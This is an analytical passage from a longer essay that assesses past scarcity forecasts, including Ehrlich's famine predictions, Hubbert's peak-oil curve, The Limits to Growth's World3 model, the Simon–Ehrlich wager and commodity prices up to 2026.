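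The improvement has stalled since about 2010. According to allAfrica's *WFP Global Outlook*, famine investigators, using their stricter test of how severe local hunger is, have confirmed only five famines since 2001, and two of them, in Sudan and Gaza, were under way in 2025. World Hunger Education Service's *New Global Report on Food Crises, 2026* (2026) reports that acute food insecurity affected about 11 per cent of people in the countries analysed in 2016 and nearly 23 per cent in 2025. Yet the share of the world's population going hungry fell from 8.7 per cent in 2022 to 8.2 per cent in 2024, as World Peace Foundation's *Though Global Food Security Improves, Famines Are More Numerous* (2025) points out. Famine can therefore return while the world as a whole has more food.

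### Ehrlich's defence

The Ehrlichs never accepted that the book had failed. In *The Population Explosion* (1990), they wrote that at least 200 million people, mostly children, had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), they called the book's detailed scenarios stories to help readers think, not predictions, though they regretted using them because critics had treated them as forecasts. They conceded that they had underestimated how much new crop varieties would raise harvests, but judged the book "much too optimistic about the future" because it had missed much of the coming environmental damage.

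A list of great famines leaves out the real deaths from everyday hunger. But children were already dying this way before 1968, and The Population Bomb forecast that things would get much worse. Instead, the world's yearly death rate fell from about 13 per 1,000 people in the late 1960s to under 8 today. The defence of the book's scenarios is fair, but it doesn't cover the unqualified statement about the 1970s on the opening page. Environmental damage may yet prove the Ehrlichs right to worry, but it is a different danger from the one they forecast for the 1970s.

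Ehrlich died in March 2026, and the argument over his record continues. On 18 November the journal PNAS published a tribute that put "failed predictions" in quotation marks, which angered Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*. Demsas writes that Ehrlich wanted the Indian government to sterilise men after a set number of children, and that India sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, sometimes making ration cards conditional on the operation. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, credits Ehrlich's book with helping to spread contraception and abortion rights, but also says it encouraged India's campaign and China's one-child policy. Many of those sterilised had no choice, and they could not undo the operation when the predicted famine did not happen. An irreversible handover to AI based on a forecast would take a similar risk with everyone's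 future.

### Hubbert's curve

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, gave the best-known method for forecasting when oil output will peak. In 1956 he applied it to the United States. It works in four steps:

1. Output is zero before the first well opens and will be zero again after the last one closes.
2. At first output grows by a steady percentage, because each discovery helps pay for the next. Later it falls, because companies have used up the large, easy fields.
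3. On a graph of yearly output, the area under the curve equals all the oil the region will ever produce. Someone who estimates that total, and knows past output, knows how much area is left to draw.
4. If the curve is symmetrical, output peaks when half the oil is gone.

Hubbert drew his 1956 curves by hand and later gave them a formula:

yearly output = k × Q × (1 − Q ÷ T)

Here Q is the oil produced so far, T is the total the region will ever produce, and k is the early growth rate. Suppose T is 200 billion barrels and k is 6 per cent. When the region has produced 20 billion barrels, yearly output is about 1.1 billion. Output peaks at 3 billion a year when the region has produced 100 billion, and is back to about 1.1 billion when it has produced 180 billion.

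Hubbert thought the United States, without Alaska, would produce about 150 billion barrels of oil in all, which put the peak in production around 1965. A higher total of 200 billion put it around 1970. A third more oil delayed the peak by only about five years because consumption was growing so fast. As long as demand keeps growing, even a large error in the estimated total changes the predicted date very little.

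American oil output peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million. For almost forty years, Hubbert's forecast looked like one of the best ever made about a natural resource. Then companies learned to get oil from shale by drilling sideways and cracking the rock with high-pressure water. Output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025. Hubbert's formula, with the numbers above and a peak in 1970, gives about 1.1 million for 2025.

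Hubbert was right that the oil fields he knew about would decline. But he wrongly treated the total oil a country can produce as fixed, when it depends on prices and methods, much as reserves do. His less famous forecasts did worse. In the same 1956 paper, he expected American natural gas output to peak around 1970 at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year. Output reached nearly 22 trillion in 1973, fell, and is now above 37 trillion. He also expected world oil output to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year, roughly half of what the world produced that year.

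### Peak oil for the world

Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, two geologists who had worked for oil companies, revived the method in *The End of Cheap Oil*, published in *Scientific American* in 1998. They estimated that the world would produce 1,800 billion barrels of conventional oil in all and had already used 800 billion. They concluded that output would start to fall before 2010. Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert, later predicted that world output would peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005.

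Campbell and Laherrère were wrong about when the world would run short of oil. World output of all oil liquids rose from about 75 million barrels a day in 1998 to about 106 million in 2025. But their forecast excluded shale oil, tar sands and other unconventional sources, and it was much more accurate for conventional oil. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reported in 2018 that conventional crude output had peaked in 2008 and had since fallen by a few per cent.

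Their total was still too low. The world has pumped roughly 770 billion barrels of crude since 1997. If a tenth of that came from sources they excluded, only about 300 billion barrels of their total would be left, or about twelve years' supply, and conventional output should by now be falling steeply. They got the date of the peak nearly right, but output has fallen only slightly since then.

### How fair is the sample?

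These forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so they can't show how often scarcity forecasts fail. Critics have reason to retell the story of *The Population Bomb*, while few people remember a forecast that came true. Forecasts of plenty have failed too. In 1883 the biologist Thomas Huxley told a fisheries exhibition in London that the great sea fisheries, including cod, were probably inexhaustible. Canada closed its Newfoundland cod fishery in 1992 after the stock collapsed. In 2000 the IEA projected that oil would cost about $21 a barrel until 2010 and that the world would use 115 million barrels a day by 2020. Oil cost about $80 a barrel in 2010, and the world used only about 100 million barrels a day in 2019, before the pandemic.

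Nobody seems to have collected all the long-range resource forecasts of a given period and scored them, which would be the proper test. A few researchers have done this for narrower groups:

- **Energy use.** Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared old forecasts of American energy use in 2000 with the real figure. Most forecasts from the 1970s were much too high. Anyone who feared a shortage on the basis of these forecasts was overestimating how much fuel people would need.
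- **Coal.** David Rutledge (2011), in *Estimating long-term world coal production with logit and probit transforms*, looked at old coal regions where mining was nearly over. Early estimates of how much coal they would yield had been too high, and curves fitted to past output did better. This supports Hubbert's approach, although unmined coal may simply mean that buyers had found something cheaper.
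- **Oil.** Adam Brandt (2007), in *Testing Hubbert*, studied output in 139 regions. Many had a clear rise and fall, but output usually rose faster than it fell, so a symmetrical curve tends to make the decline look too steep.
- **Population.** The US National Research Council, in *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), checked the UN's past projections of world population in 2000. Most were within about 4 per cent.

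Forecasters have made errors in both directions, though some long-range forecasts have been very good. The UN forecast population well. Ehrlich also had roughly the right number of people in his famine forecasts, but he got the consequences wrong. This record is a reason to distrust a confident date for collapse, but it doesn't show that every warning is false.

The table includes the two forecasts of plenty for comparison.

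| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthus, 1798 | Limited food always holds population down and keeps the poor near subsistence | Eight times as many people, with more food each | The mechanism, at least since about 1800 |
| Jevons, 1865 | Dearer coal checks British growth within a century | Coal peaked in 1913 and Britain lost its lead, but it grew richer on other fuels | The importance of coal; he was right about the lost lead |
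| von Foerster, 1960 | Infinite population on 13 November 2026 | 8.3 billion people and slowing growth | The mechanism |
| The Paddocks, 1967 | Famine from 1975 that American aid could not prevent | India, Egypt and Haiti had no great famine | The mechanism |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | About 3.8 million died in great famines | The mechanism; he was right about population |
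| Hubbert, 1956, United States | Oil peaks between 1965 and 1970, then declines | Peak in 1970, decline until 2008, then new records | The fixed total; he was right about the date and the older fields |
| Hubbert, 1956, world | Oil peaks around 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year | About twice that in 2000, and still more since | The total, the height and the date |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | Conventional oil declines before 2010 | Conventional crude peaked in 2008 and slipped slightly; all oil kept growing | The total and the steepness of the decline; they were nearly right about the date |
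| Huxley, 1883 | Great sea fisheries are probably inexhaustible | Newfoundland's cod collapsed by 1992 | The mechanism: fishing fleets became powerful enough to empty the sea |
| IEA, 2000 | Oil at $21 until 2010; use of 115 million barrels a day by 2020 | About $80 in 2010; about 100 million barrels a day in 2019 | Both the price and the growth in use |

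## Has The Limits to Growth been refuted?

Most of the failed forecasts of famine and exhausted fuel dealt with one resource. *The Limits to Growth* is harder to judge because it dealt with several at once, and its authors denied that they were making predictions. It did not say the world would run out of metals or oil by 2000, though that is the most common charge against it. But its main scenario has industry starting to decline around 2015, which didn't happen, and it matches later data mostly in projecting growth.

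### How World3 works

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) used World3, a computer model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the report, to trace five things from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. Each is a world total or average, and the model has no countries, wars or elections. A single resource represents every fuel and metal, and a single long-lived pollutant represents lead, pesticides, radioactive waste and the rest.

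Two loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories build more factories. Hunger, pollution and more expensive resources slow this growth, but often late. A pollutant may take 20 years to make people ill, for example, and a population with many young people keeps growing for decades after couples start having fewer children. Population and industry can therefore grow past the level the planet can support, and then fall. *The Limits to Growth* calls this "overshoot and collapse".

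Resource depletion causes the fall by increasing the share of capital needed for extraction. In World3, that share stays at 5 per cent until about half the original resources are gone. It then rises to about 50 per cent when 30 per cent of the resources are left, and to 60 per cent when 25 per cent are left.

Suppose the world has 100 machines, 7 wear out each year, and every 5 machines outside the mines can build one new machine a year. With 5 machines in the mines, the other 95 can build 19. That replaces the 7 and leaves the equivalent of 12 for farms, hospitals, consumer goods and growth. With 50 in the mines, the rest can build 10, which leaves 3. With 70 in the mines, the rest can build only 6, so the stock of machines shrinks even if they build only replacements. Industry can therefore collapse while plenty of ore and fuel is still in the ground.

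### What the runs show

In the standard run, people go on having children, investing and consuming much as they did between 1900 and 1970. The team assumed that the world in 1970 had 250 years' supply of resources at that year's rate of use. As resources become more expensive, industry eventually declines, farms lose their fertiliser and fuel, and deaths rise. The team left the vertical scales off the graphs and called the exact timing "not meaningful". The Australian researcher Graham Turner nevertheless took dates from the model's output. In his paper *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), industrial output per person falls from about 2015, death rates rise from about 2020, and population falls from about 2030 by roughly half a billion a decade.

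Doubling the resources only postpones the collapse. Industry grows for longer, until pollution exceeds what nature can absorb, and people die from pollution and lack of food. The 1972 book gives no dates for this run. In a similar run in the 2004 edition, industry grows for about 20 years longer than in the standard run, and population peaks around 2040.

*The Limits to Growth* also simulated a world with improved technology in every sector at once: nuclear power, recycling, pollution control, doubled crop yields and perfect birth control. Growth in the simulation still ended before 2100, when soil erosion, resource scarcity and pollution occurred together.

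The stabilised run has no such collapse. Births equal deaths from 1975, and from 1990 investment only replaces capital that wears out. Each unit of industrial output uses a quarter of the resources it did in 1970. Average life expectancy is nearly 70 years, and average income is about three times the 1970 world average. In a gentler version, couples want two children on average and have perfect birth control, so population levels off later and at a higher level. When these gentler policies start in 2000 instead of 1975, Meadows and colleagues find food and resource shortages before 2100. During the 25-year delay, the model world uses about as many resources as it would have used in 125 years under the earlier start.

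### The table of reserve lifetimes

The claim that the report predicted metals running out comes from a table that has nothing to do with World3. For each mineral, the team divided known reserves by yearly use to get a lifetime at constant use. They then worked out how long the same reserves would last if use kept growing:

years = ln(r × s + 1) ÷ r

*The Limits to Growth* calculates how many years a resource will last under growing use as ln(rs + 1)/r, where s is its lifetime in years at constant use, r is the yearly growth rate of use, and ln is the natural logarithm. Oil reserves equalled 31 years of constant use, but use was growing by 3.9 per cent a year, so the formula gives 20 years, or 50 with five times the reserves. Gold would last 11 years at constant use, 9 with growing use, and 29 with growing use and five times the reserves.

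Critics added the figures in the table's middle column to 1972 and claimed the report had predicted that oil would run out by 1992 and gold by 1981. Turner (2008) points out in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* that some of them quoted that column and ignored the one for larger reserves. The French engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici makes a fair comparison in *The limits to growth*: oil companies declared enough reserves for 40 years of use in 2000, and nobody takes them to have predicted that oil would run out in 2040.

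*The Limits to Growth* is partly responsible for this. It called the middle figure the "probable lifetime" of a resource if growth continued, and said copper "would actually last only 21 years". Even its figure for five times the copper reserves was only 48 years, which ended around 2020, and copper mines are producing more than ever. But it also said that real supplies would depend on costs, technology and substitutes, and its more detailed model of chromium gave 125 years instead of 95. Its actual forecast was that most important minerals would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially, which can't be checked in full until about 2072.

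### How well has the model matched the data?

Turner's 2008 paper compared three of the original runs with data for 1970 to 2000. Some of World3's quantities have no direct measure, so he used carbon dioxide for pollution, and literacy and electricity use for services such as health and education. He counted only fuels as resources, because he judged that metals were plentiful or replaceable enough not to hold industry back. The table shows how far each run was above or below the data in 2000.

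| In 2000 | Standard run | Technology in every sector | Stabilised run (gentler version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Death rate | +40% | −10% | 0% |
| Industrial output per person | +5% | +35% | +10% |
| Food per person | −5% | +100% | +25% |
| Services per person | −5% to +30% | +35% to +80% | +45% to +90% |
| Resources left | −25% to −5% | 0% to +30% | −10% to +20% |
| Pollution | +15% | −55% | −55% |

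The standard run fits best overall, and its figures for food and industry are impressively close for a model built in the early 1970s. It does worse on resources, whose depletion causes its collapse. In 2000, resources in the standard run were shrinking 1.8 to 5 times as fast as Turner estimated they were in the real world. He estimated that 76 to 91 per cent of fuel remained, far above the level at which World3 starts diverting much capital to extraction.

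In 2014, using data to about 2010, Turner again found that the standard run fitted best, and he suggested that collapse might already be under way. He cited oil's energy return on investment (EROI), then estimated at 10 to 20, as evidence that the resource loop was operating. At those values, extraction takes 5 to 10 per cent of the energy produced, which he matched to the share of capital used for extraction in World3. But that share is 5 per cent in World3 even when resources are plentiful, so the match shows at most that the share may have begun to rise.

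The economist John Quiggin objected in *Is global collapse imminent?* (2014) that Turner had in effect dated the collapse to 2015. Industrial output per person did not start falling then. According to UN figures, manufacturing output per person was roughly a sixth higher in 2023 than in 2015. The world's death rate rose in 2020, but the cause was a pandemic, and the rate has since come back down. If the standard run is read as a dated forecast, its first turning point is already off by years.

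In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared data with the 2004 version of World3 and, unlike Turner, found that the closest runs were the one with doubled resources and the one with technology in every sector. In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues suggest that the two studies may disagree because they used different versions of the model and slightly different measures.

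Nebel and colleagues then used a program to adjust 35 of the model's settings, repeatedly and one at a time, to bring its output closer to about 50 years of data on eight measures. The combined error fell by 18 per cent, from 0.332 to 0.272. In the adjusted model, a shortage of resources still causes collapse between 2024 and 2030.

Some of the new settings are hard to believe. The delay before pollution does harm rises from 20 years to more than 110, and the labour force rises from 75 to 102 per cent of people of working age. The fit also worsened for food, resources and human welfare. A program that can change so many settings may improve the overall fit without finding the true causes. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of the peak is unreliable, and that their data on industrial production showed slower growth but no turning point.

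### Why a good match says little about collapse

If two cars are travelling on a motorway at 100 kilometres an hour, one with fuel for 50 kilometres and the other with fuel for 100, their speeds are identical for the first half hour. Even a perfect record of speed from that half hour can't show which car will stop first or whether either driver will refuel.

The data so far are a poor basis for choosing between World3's runs. Turner acknowledges that every 1972 scenario was still growing in 2000. In the comparison by Nebel and colleagues, the standard run has an error of 0.332 and the run with doubled resources 0.347, a difference of less than 5 per cent. But the standard run leads to a resource shortage, while the run with doubled resources leads to a pollution crisis about two decades later. A world in which industry switches to other energy sources in time could have produced much the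 same data up to now.

Turner's best reply is that the parts of World3 affect one another, so a serious mistake in one should make others fit the data worse. This is a good reason to trust the parts that have been active since 1970, such as the links between industry, food and population growth. It gives little reason to trust the model's steep rise in extraction costs, because that rise has barely affected the output so far. If the data would look the same whether or not a collapse was coming, someone who thought collapse 30 per cent likely before seeing them should still think so afterwards.

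*Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, a post on Ugo Bardi's blog, grants that models are not predictions, but argues that collapse is now close enough to forecast almost as meteorologists forecast a tropical storm's path. However, meteorologists can test their models on thousands of earlier storms, and there is no earlier collapse of a global industrial economy on which to test a forecast of this one.

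### The economists' case and the replies

In 1973, the economist William Nordhaus attacked World3's prototype, built by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester, in a paper subtitled "Measurement Without Data". Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not drawn the model's relationships from real data, and that the model left out technical progress and the search for substitutes when a material becomes scarce.

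Forrester and his colleagues replied that Nordhaus had tested the equations individually when he should have tested how they behave together. Turner makes the same objection to Nordhaus's second critique, in 1992, of the model's later version. This reply answers complaints about a single equation, but feedback between equations can't make up for missing evidence about what the equations should be.

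Meadows and colleagues had so little data on how pollution affects health that they drew a "best guess" curve, in which ten times the pollution of 1970 has almost no effect on life expectancy and a hundred times does great harm. The general pattern survived when they tried other curves, but the collapse in the run with doubled resources still depends on pollution doing severe harm at some level, and they didn't know what level. Turner measures pollution by the rise in carbon dioxide since 1900, which is now about five times what it was in 1970. Carbon dioxide could do serious damage through the climate at levels that are nearly harmless in World3, so the model could also be too optimistic.

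*Models of Doom* (1973), by a group at the University of Sussex, makes probably the most important criticism. The 1972 model runs that tested better technology introduced improvements such as recycling in single steps, and growth then caught up with them. The Sussex group found that if technology instead kept improving by even a percent or two a year in the right places, it could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

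The formula from the reserve table shows why this matters so much. A stock that would last 250 years at the current rate of use lasts about 60 if use grows by 4 per cent a year. Doubling the stock extends that to only 76 years. Cutting use to a quarter of its current level instead extends it to 93, if use then grows at the same 4 per cent. But if use shrinks by just 0.4 per cent a year, the stock never runs out. That could happen in a growing economy, for example if output grew by 3 per cent a year while the resources needed for each unit of output fell by 3.4 per cent.

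The modellers answered that new technology costs money, arrives late and often moves the pressure elsewhere. Irrigation, for example, can save a harvest but drain a river. In their 1992 and 2004 editions they made technology respond to problems as they arose. They are right that nobody can assume endless improvement. But World3 can't show how fast technology will improve, because the modeller has to supply that rate. Nordhaus estimated in 1992 that limits on resources and the environment would slow economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. If growth fell from 2 per cent a year to 1.7 per cent, the economy would be about 5.4 times as large after a century instead of 7.2 times, which is a real loss but not a collapse. His estimate also depends on assumptions, above all that other inputs can keep replacing natural resources.

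Another dispute is about how sensitive World3 is to its settings. Critics showed in the 1970s that changing three industrial settings by 10 per cent greatly altered the model's output. Turner repeated the test and still found a collapse, after output per person had stayed level for decades. He also tried making unconventional fuels cheaper to extract, which delayed the collapse by one to two decades and made it steeper. Both results support the modellers' claim that overshoot persists in World3 when the settings change. They also show that small changes can move the date by decades, which could be long enough to replace the scarce resource.

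### What the model can support as a forecast

*The Limits to Growth* claimed that if the growth trends of 1972 continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, most likely followed by a sudden decline in population and industry. Population growth has since slowed by more than half, so the trends have already partly changed. The hundred years don't end until 2072, so the claim has been neither refuted nor confirmed. A narrower version of the argument is sound. Physical growth can't continue forever on a finite planet, and slow reactions make overshoot more likely. That is a good reason to act early on problems such as climate change, but we can't infer from it when a collapse would happen or how likely one is.

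Replacing fossil fuels would also weaken the case for the standard run. Turner wrote in 2008 that, in World3, switching to renewable energy would be broadly equivalent to having unlimited resources. He added that the model then reaches other limits, and that renewable energy might not arrive fast enough. An argument for collapse that relies on World3 would therefore have to show that the switch will fail, or that pollution or limits on farmland will cause industry to collapse anyway.

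World3 gives even less support to the claim that a collapse would be permanent. Meadows and colleagues wrote that the model is valid only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins, because people would then change how they behaved. They warned that survivors would have "very little left" to build a new society with, but that was their judgement, not a result of the model. Even if the downward half of the standard run were reliable, it would leave billions of people alive in 2100, with average living standards like those of the early twentieth century. Most would be far poorer than people are now. People with a similar standard of living built the industrial world of 1972, although they had richer ores and fuel that was easier to reach.

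## What do prices and wagers show about growing scarcity?

In World3, a resource crisis begins when extraction takes a growing share of the economy's effort. If that were happening now, fuels and metals should be getting more expensive compared with everything else. Economists therefore often test for scarcity with the real price, which is the price adjusted for inflation. If copper goes from $8,000 a tonne to $12,000 while prices in general rise 50 per cent, its real price hasn't changed.

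A mineral's real price may rise because miners have to dig deeper or mine poorer ore, or because owners hold back supplies that they expect to sell for more later. Either way, buyers must give up more of other things for each tonne.

But a resource can become scarce without its price rising. The price of coal covers mining and transport, but usually not the harm its carbon dioxide does. Subsidies can also keep prices low. Farmers in the Indian state of Punjab get free electricity for their pumps, so groundwater costs them almost nothing even as the water table sinks.

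Prices can also change sharply without any change in how much of a resource is left in the ground. The oil exporters' cartel, OPEC, roughly quadrupled the price of oil in 1973 and 1974. In April 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand and storage tanks were filling up, the price of one American oil contract fell below zero.

### The wager of 1980

The economist Julian Simon thought that scarcity tends to correct itself. Iowa State University's *Is the Simon abundance index any good?* explains this through his distinction between physical and economic availability. When a material becomes physically scarce, its price rises, and people respond by finding more, wasting less, recycling or switching to something else. The material can then become cheap again even though the Earth contains no more of it.

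In *Social Science Quarterly*, Simon offered to bet $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run, provided governments didn't control their prices. His opponent could choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Paul Ehrlich, whose famine forecasts for the 1970s had failed, accepted along with the physicists John Harte and John Holdren.

On 29 September 1980, Ehrlich's side bought, on paper, $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Ten years later, the two sides would price the same quantities again and correct for inflation. If the metals were worth more than $1,000, Simon would pay the difference, and if they were worth less, Ehrlich's side would pay it. Simon took the bigger risk, because the metals could lose at most $1,000 in value but could gain much more.

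Tin shows how the calculation worked. In 1980 it cost $8.72 a pound, so $200 bought about 22.9 pounds. By 1990 the price had fallen to $3.88 a pound, and the same tin was worth $89. Consumer prices had risen by nearly 60 per cent, so $89 bought only what $56 had bought in 1980. The drop from $200 to $56 added about $144 to Ehrlich's bill. Copper, whose real price fell by about 24 per cent, added $48.

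All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Weeks (2014) reports in *The Bet*, a review of Paul Sabin's history of the wager, that Ehrlich enclosed a sheet of metal prices but no note.

About a quarter of Simon's winnings came from tin, and its price fell for a reason that neither man's theory covered. The International Tin Council, which governments had set up, bought tin to support the price until it ran out of money in 1985, and the market then collapsed.

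Ehrlich did not change his mind. Donella Meadows, lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, quotes him comparing Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and says all is going well as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually, but he worried more about the planet's declining capacity to absorb what people do to it.

Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a different bet, on fifteen trends that they expected to get worse over ten years, including carbon dioxide in the air, cropland per person and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused, comparing it to betting on the condition of an Olympic track when he wanted to bet on how fast the athletes would run. He would have lost on eleven of the fifteen, according to a 2021 appraisal by Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak. Simon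 had a point about some of the trends, since people can eat better with less cropland each if harvests improve. But rising carbon dioxide can do serious damage that metal prices would not reflect.

Other wagers went against the optimists. In 1996 Simon bet the forestry professor David South $1,000 that timber would become cheaper in real terms within five years, but Simon conceded the following year. In 2000 another economist bet South that oil, then about $30 a barrel, would fall to $25 in real terms by 2010. Oil was at $81 a barrel when the economist paid South.

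### Who would have won in other decades?

*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, with the same five metals and equal sums on each. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 periods (61.6 per cent), with an average gain of 12.8 per cent. He would also have won 59.5 per cent of the 25-year periods. The paper concludes that Simon was lucky, because the actual bet covered one of Ehrlich's fifteen worst decades.

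The starting date matters so much because metal prices swing widely over periods of ten years or more. Suppose a price has no long-run trend but takes ten years to fall from $150 to $50, and another ten to climb back. The price will fall by two-thirds during a ten-year bet that starts at the top and triple during one that starts at the bottom. Simon and Ehrlich started near the end of the 1970s boom. The best ten years for Ehrlich's side ran from 1998, when metals were cheap, to 2008, near the height of a boom that owed much to China's growth. *Luck or Skill?* (2009), an earlier working paper by Kiel and colleagues, had data only to 2007 and put Ehrlich's average gain at 10.5 per cent.

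The 99 periods also provide much less evidence than 99 separate periods would, because neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years and only ten separate decades fit into the whole span. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier study by David McClintick and Ross Emmett, which found that Simon would have won bets on five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a single bet on the whole century.

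Staking equal sums on each metal also favours Ehrlich when prices are volatile. Suppose the price of tin doubles over a decade while the price of copper halves. The $200 of tin becomes $400 and the $200 of copper becomes $100, so Ehrlich gains $100. If tin then halves and copper doubles over the next decade, he gains another $100 on new $200 stakes, even though both metals are back at their original prices. His 61 wins therefore don't show that metals were becoming scarcer, though Kiel and colleagues are right that Simon's single win couldn't show the opposite.

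Hannah Ritchie scored each metal separately in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), and Simon and Ehrlich came out about even. She found that all five metals cost roughly what they did in 1900, apart perhaps from chromium, whose average price has been higher in recent decades. The world now mines 40 times as much copper a year as it did in 1900, and 250 times as much nickel. That is better evidence for Simon than his winning the original bet, because supply grew this much without a lasting rise in price.

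### The longer record

In the classic study of this kind, *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse measured how much labour and capital American producers needed per unit of output between 1870 and 1957. By 1957, mines needed less than a quarter as much as in the late nineteenth century and farms less than half, but forestry needed about 50% more.

Barnett and Morse also compared the prices of raw materials with those of other goods, and found that the relative prices of minerals and farm products had stayed roughly level. Mining had become far more efficient, but so had manufacturing. A real price can therefore stay flat while deposits are being depleted, if better methods raise mining productivity, despite poorer ore, about as fast as productivity rises elsewhere.

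The economist David Jacks has assembled a longer and wider record, covering 42 commodities from 1850, that is less favourable to Simon. In *From boom to bust*, Jacks (2024) calculates that by 2023 real commodity prices had risen by 41 per cent since 1900, 47 per cent since 1950 and 16 per cent since 1975. He weights each commodity by the value of its production in 1975. The first two figures imply that prices were slightly lower in 1950 than in 1900, so the whole increase came after 1950.

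This can be true even though Ritchie's metals show no trend, because oil has a very large weight. Over the long run, oil has tended to become more expensive in real terms and grain cheaper. A 41 per cent rise over 123 years is also only 0.28 per cent a year. Jacks finds three complete cycles around the trend, the last of which began in 1996, peaked in 2010 and was close to its low point in 2023.

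### Prices in hours of work

The Simon Abundance Index gives a much more optimistic result because it adjusts prices for wages instead of inflation. Human Progress publishes the index and is a project of the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank where Simon was a senior fellow. The index divides a commodity's money price by hourly pay to get its "time price", the number of hours someone must work to buy it.

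In Human Progress' *Simon Abundance Index* (2026), the time prices of 50 commodities fell by an average of 70.9 per cent between 1980 and 2025. What took an hour's work in 1980 now takes about 18 minutes, so an hour's pay buys 3.44 times as much. The index then multiplies this by population growth:

index = 1.850 × 3.44 × 100 = 636.4

Human Progress says the planet is more than six times better supplied per person, but the per-person figure is 3.44. The index would double if the population doubled and time prices stayed the same, even though nobody could afford more. The index also starts in 1980, when many commodities were unusually expensive, and is still about 9 per cent below its 2020 peak.

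Wage-based and inflation-based prices differ because pay usually rises faster than prices. Suppose a kilogram of copper goes from $2 to $12 while consumer prices quadruple and hourly pay rises from $5 to $40. The real price, which adjusts for inflation, has risen by 50 per cent. But a worker who once needed 24 minutes to earn the price of the copper now needs 18, so its time price has fallen by 25 per cent. Workers can afford copper more easily, even though it has become more expensive compared with other things they buy.

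Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021) argues that Simon would have won by more if the bet had measured prices in hours of work. These time prices are the better guide to living standards, but they are a poor way to detect depletion because they can fall when more productive factories and offices raise wages, even if mines are getting worse.

The result also depends on whose pay goes into the calculation. A tonne of copper cost an ordinary American employee about 320 hours' pay in 1980 and about the same in 2025. The index averages 42 countries, and pay in some of them, such as China, has grown far faster than in the United States.

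### Food, oil and copper up to 2026

The table gives approximate yearly average prices in 2025 dollars, adjusted with the US consumer price index. The 2025 wheat price comes from the World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2026).

| Real price | 1980 | 2000 | 2011 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, per barrel | $145 | $53 | $160 | $69 |
| Copper, per tonne | $8,500 | $3,400 | $12,600 | $9,900 |
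| Wheat, per tonne | $675 | $215 | $455 | $243 |

Between 1980 and 2025, oil prices fell by about half and wheat prices by almost two-thirds, while copper prices rose by about a sixth. Between 2000 and 2025, all three rose, and copper prices almost tripled.

In October 2025, the World Bank's *Inflationary Pressures Ease, But Geopolitical Tensions Cloud Outlook* (2025) forecast that commodity prices would fall by 7 per cent in 2026, to a six-year low. A year later, the Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026) instead forecast a large rise because of war in the Middle East, disrupted grain shipments and El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that upsets harvests. The Bank expected the world's oil supply to fall by 5.2 per cent over the year, the largest drop in more than four decades apart from 2020.

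Oil passed $110 a barrel in mid-October. *The Commodity Markets Outlook in eight charts* (World Bank, 2026) forecasts an average of $91 for the year, or about $88 in 2025 dollars, and then a decline to $70 by 2028. Natural gas prices suggest that blocked shipping is the main cause of the high prices. By September, liquefied gas cost more than twice as much in Europe and Asia as before the conflict, while gas in the United States was generally cheaper than in February.

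Food prices rose too, but from a fairly low level. FAO (2026) put its index of world food prices at 132.0 in November, 5.4 per cent higher than a year earlier. The index was 17.6 per cent below its March 2022 peak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (2026). The index averaged almost the same in 2011, but US consumer prices have since risen by nearly half, so food is now about a third cheaper in real terms. FAO expects the 2026 cereal harvest to be 1.7 per cent smaller than the last one, but still slightly larger than the amount the world will use.

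Copper prices are harder to interpret. Mining Weekly's *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data* (2026) reports that copper reached a record $14,779 a tonne on 8 September. Part of the rise came from a shock, as traders moved metal into the United States before expected tariffs and left less for everyone else, according to IANS's *Copper hits record high above $14,500 on US tariff fears* (2026). But The Brussels Times' *Copper prices reach record high* (2026) describes a persistent gap between supply and demand, as power grids, AI and defence industries need more of the metal. The September price was not a record after adjusting for inflation, because the February 2011 peak of $10,190 equals over $15,000 in today's money. The evidence for a rising trend is stronger for copper than for the other two, although its price was so low in 2000 that part of the increase since then is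 a recovery.

Jacks has also studied how much commodity prices fluctuate, using data since 1700. Kirchner reports in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that Jacks found little long-run trend in volatility, but much larger swings when war or protectionism cut countries off from one another. The events of 2026 fit that pattern.

### From higher costs to collapse

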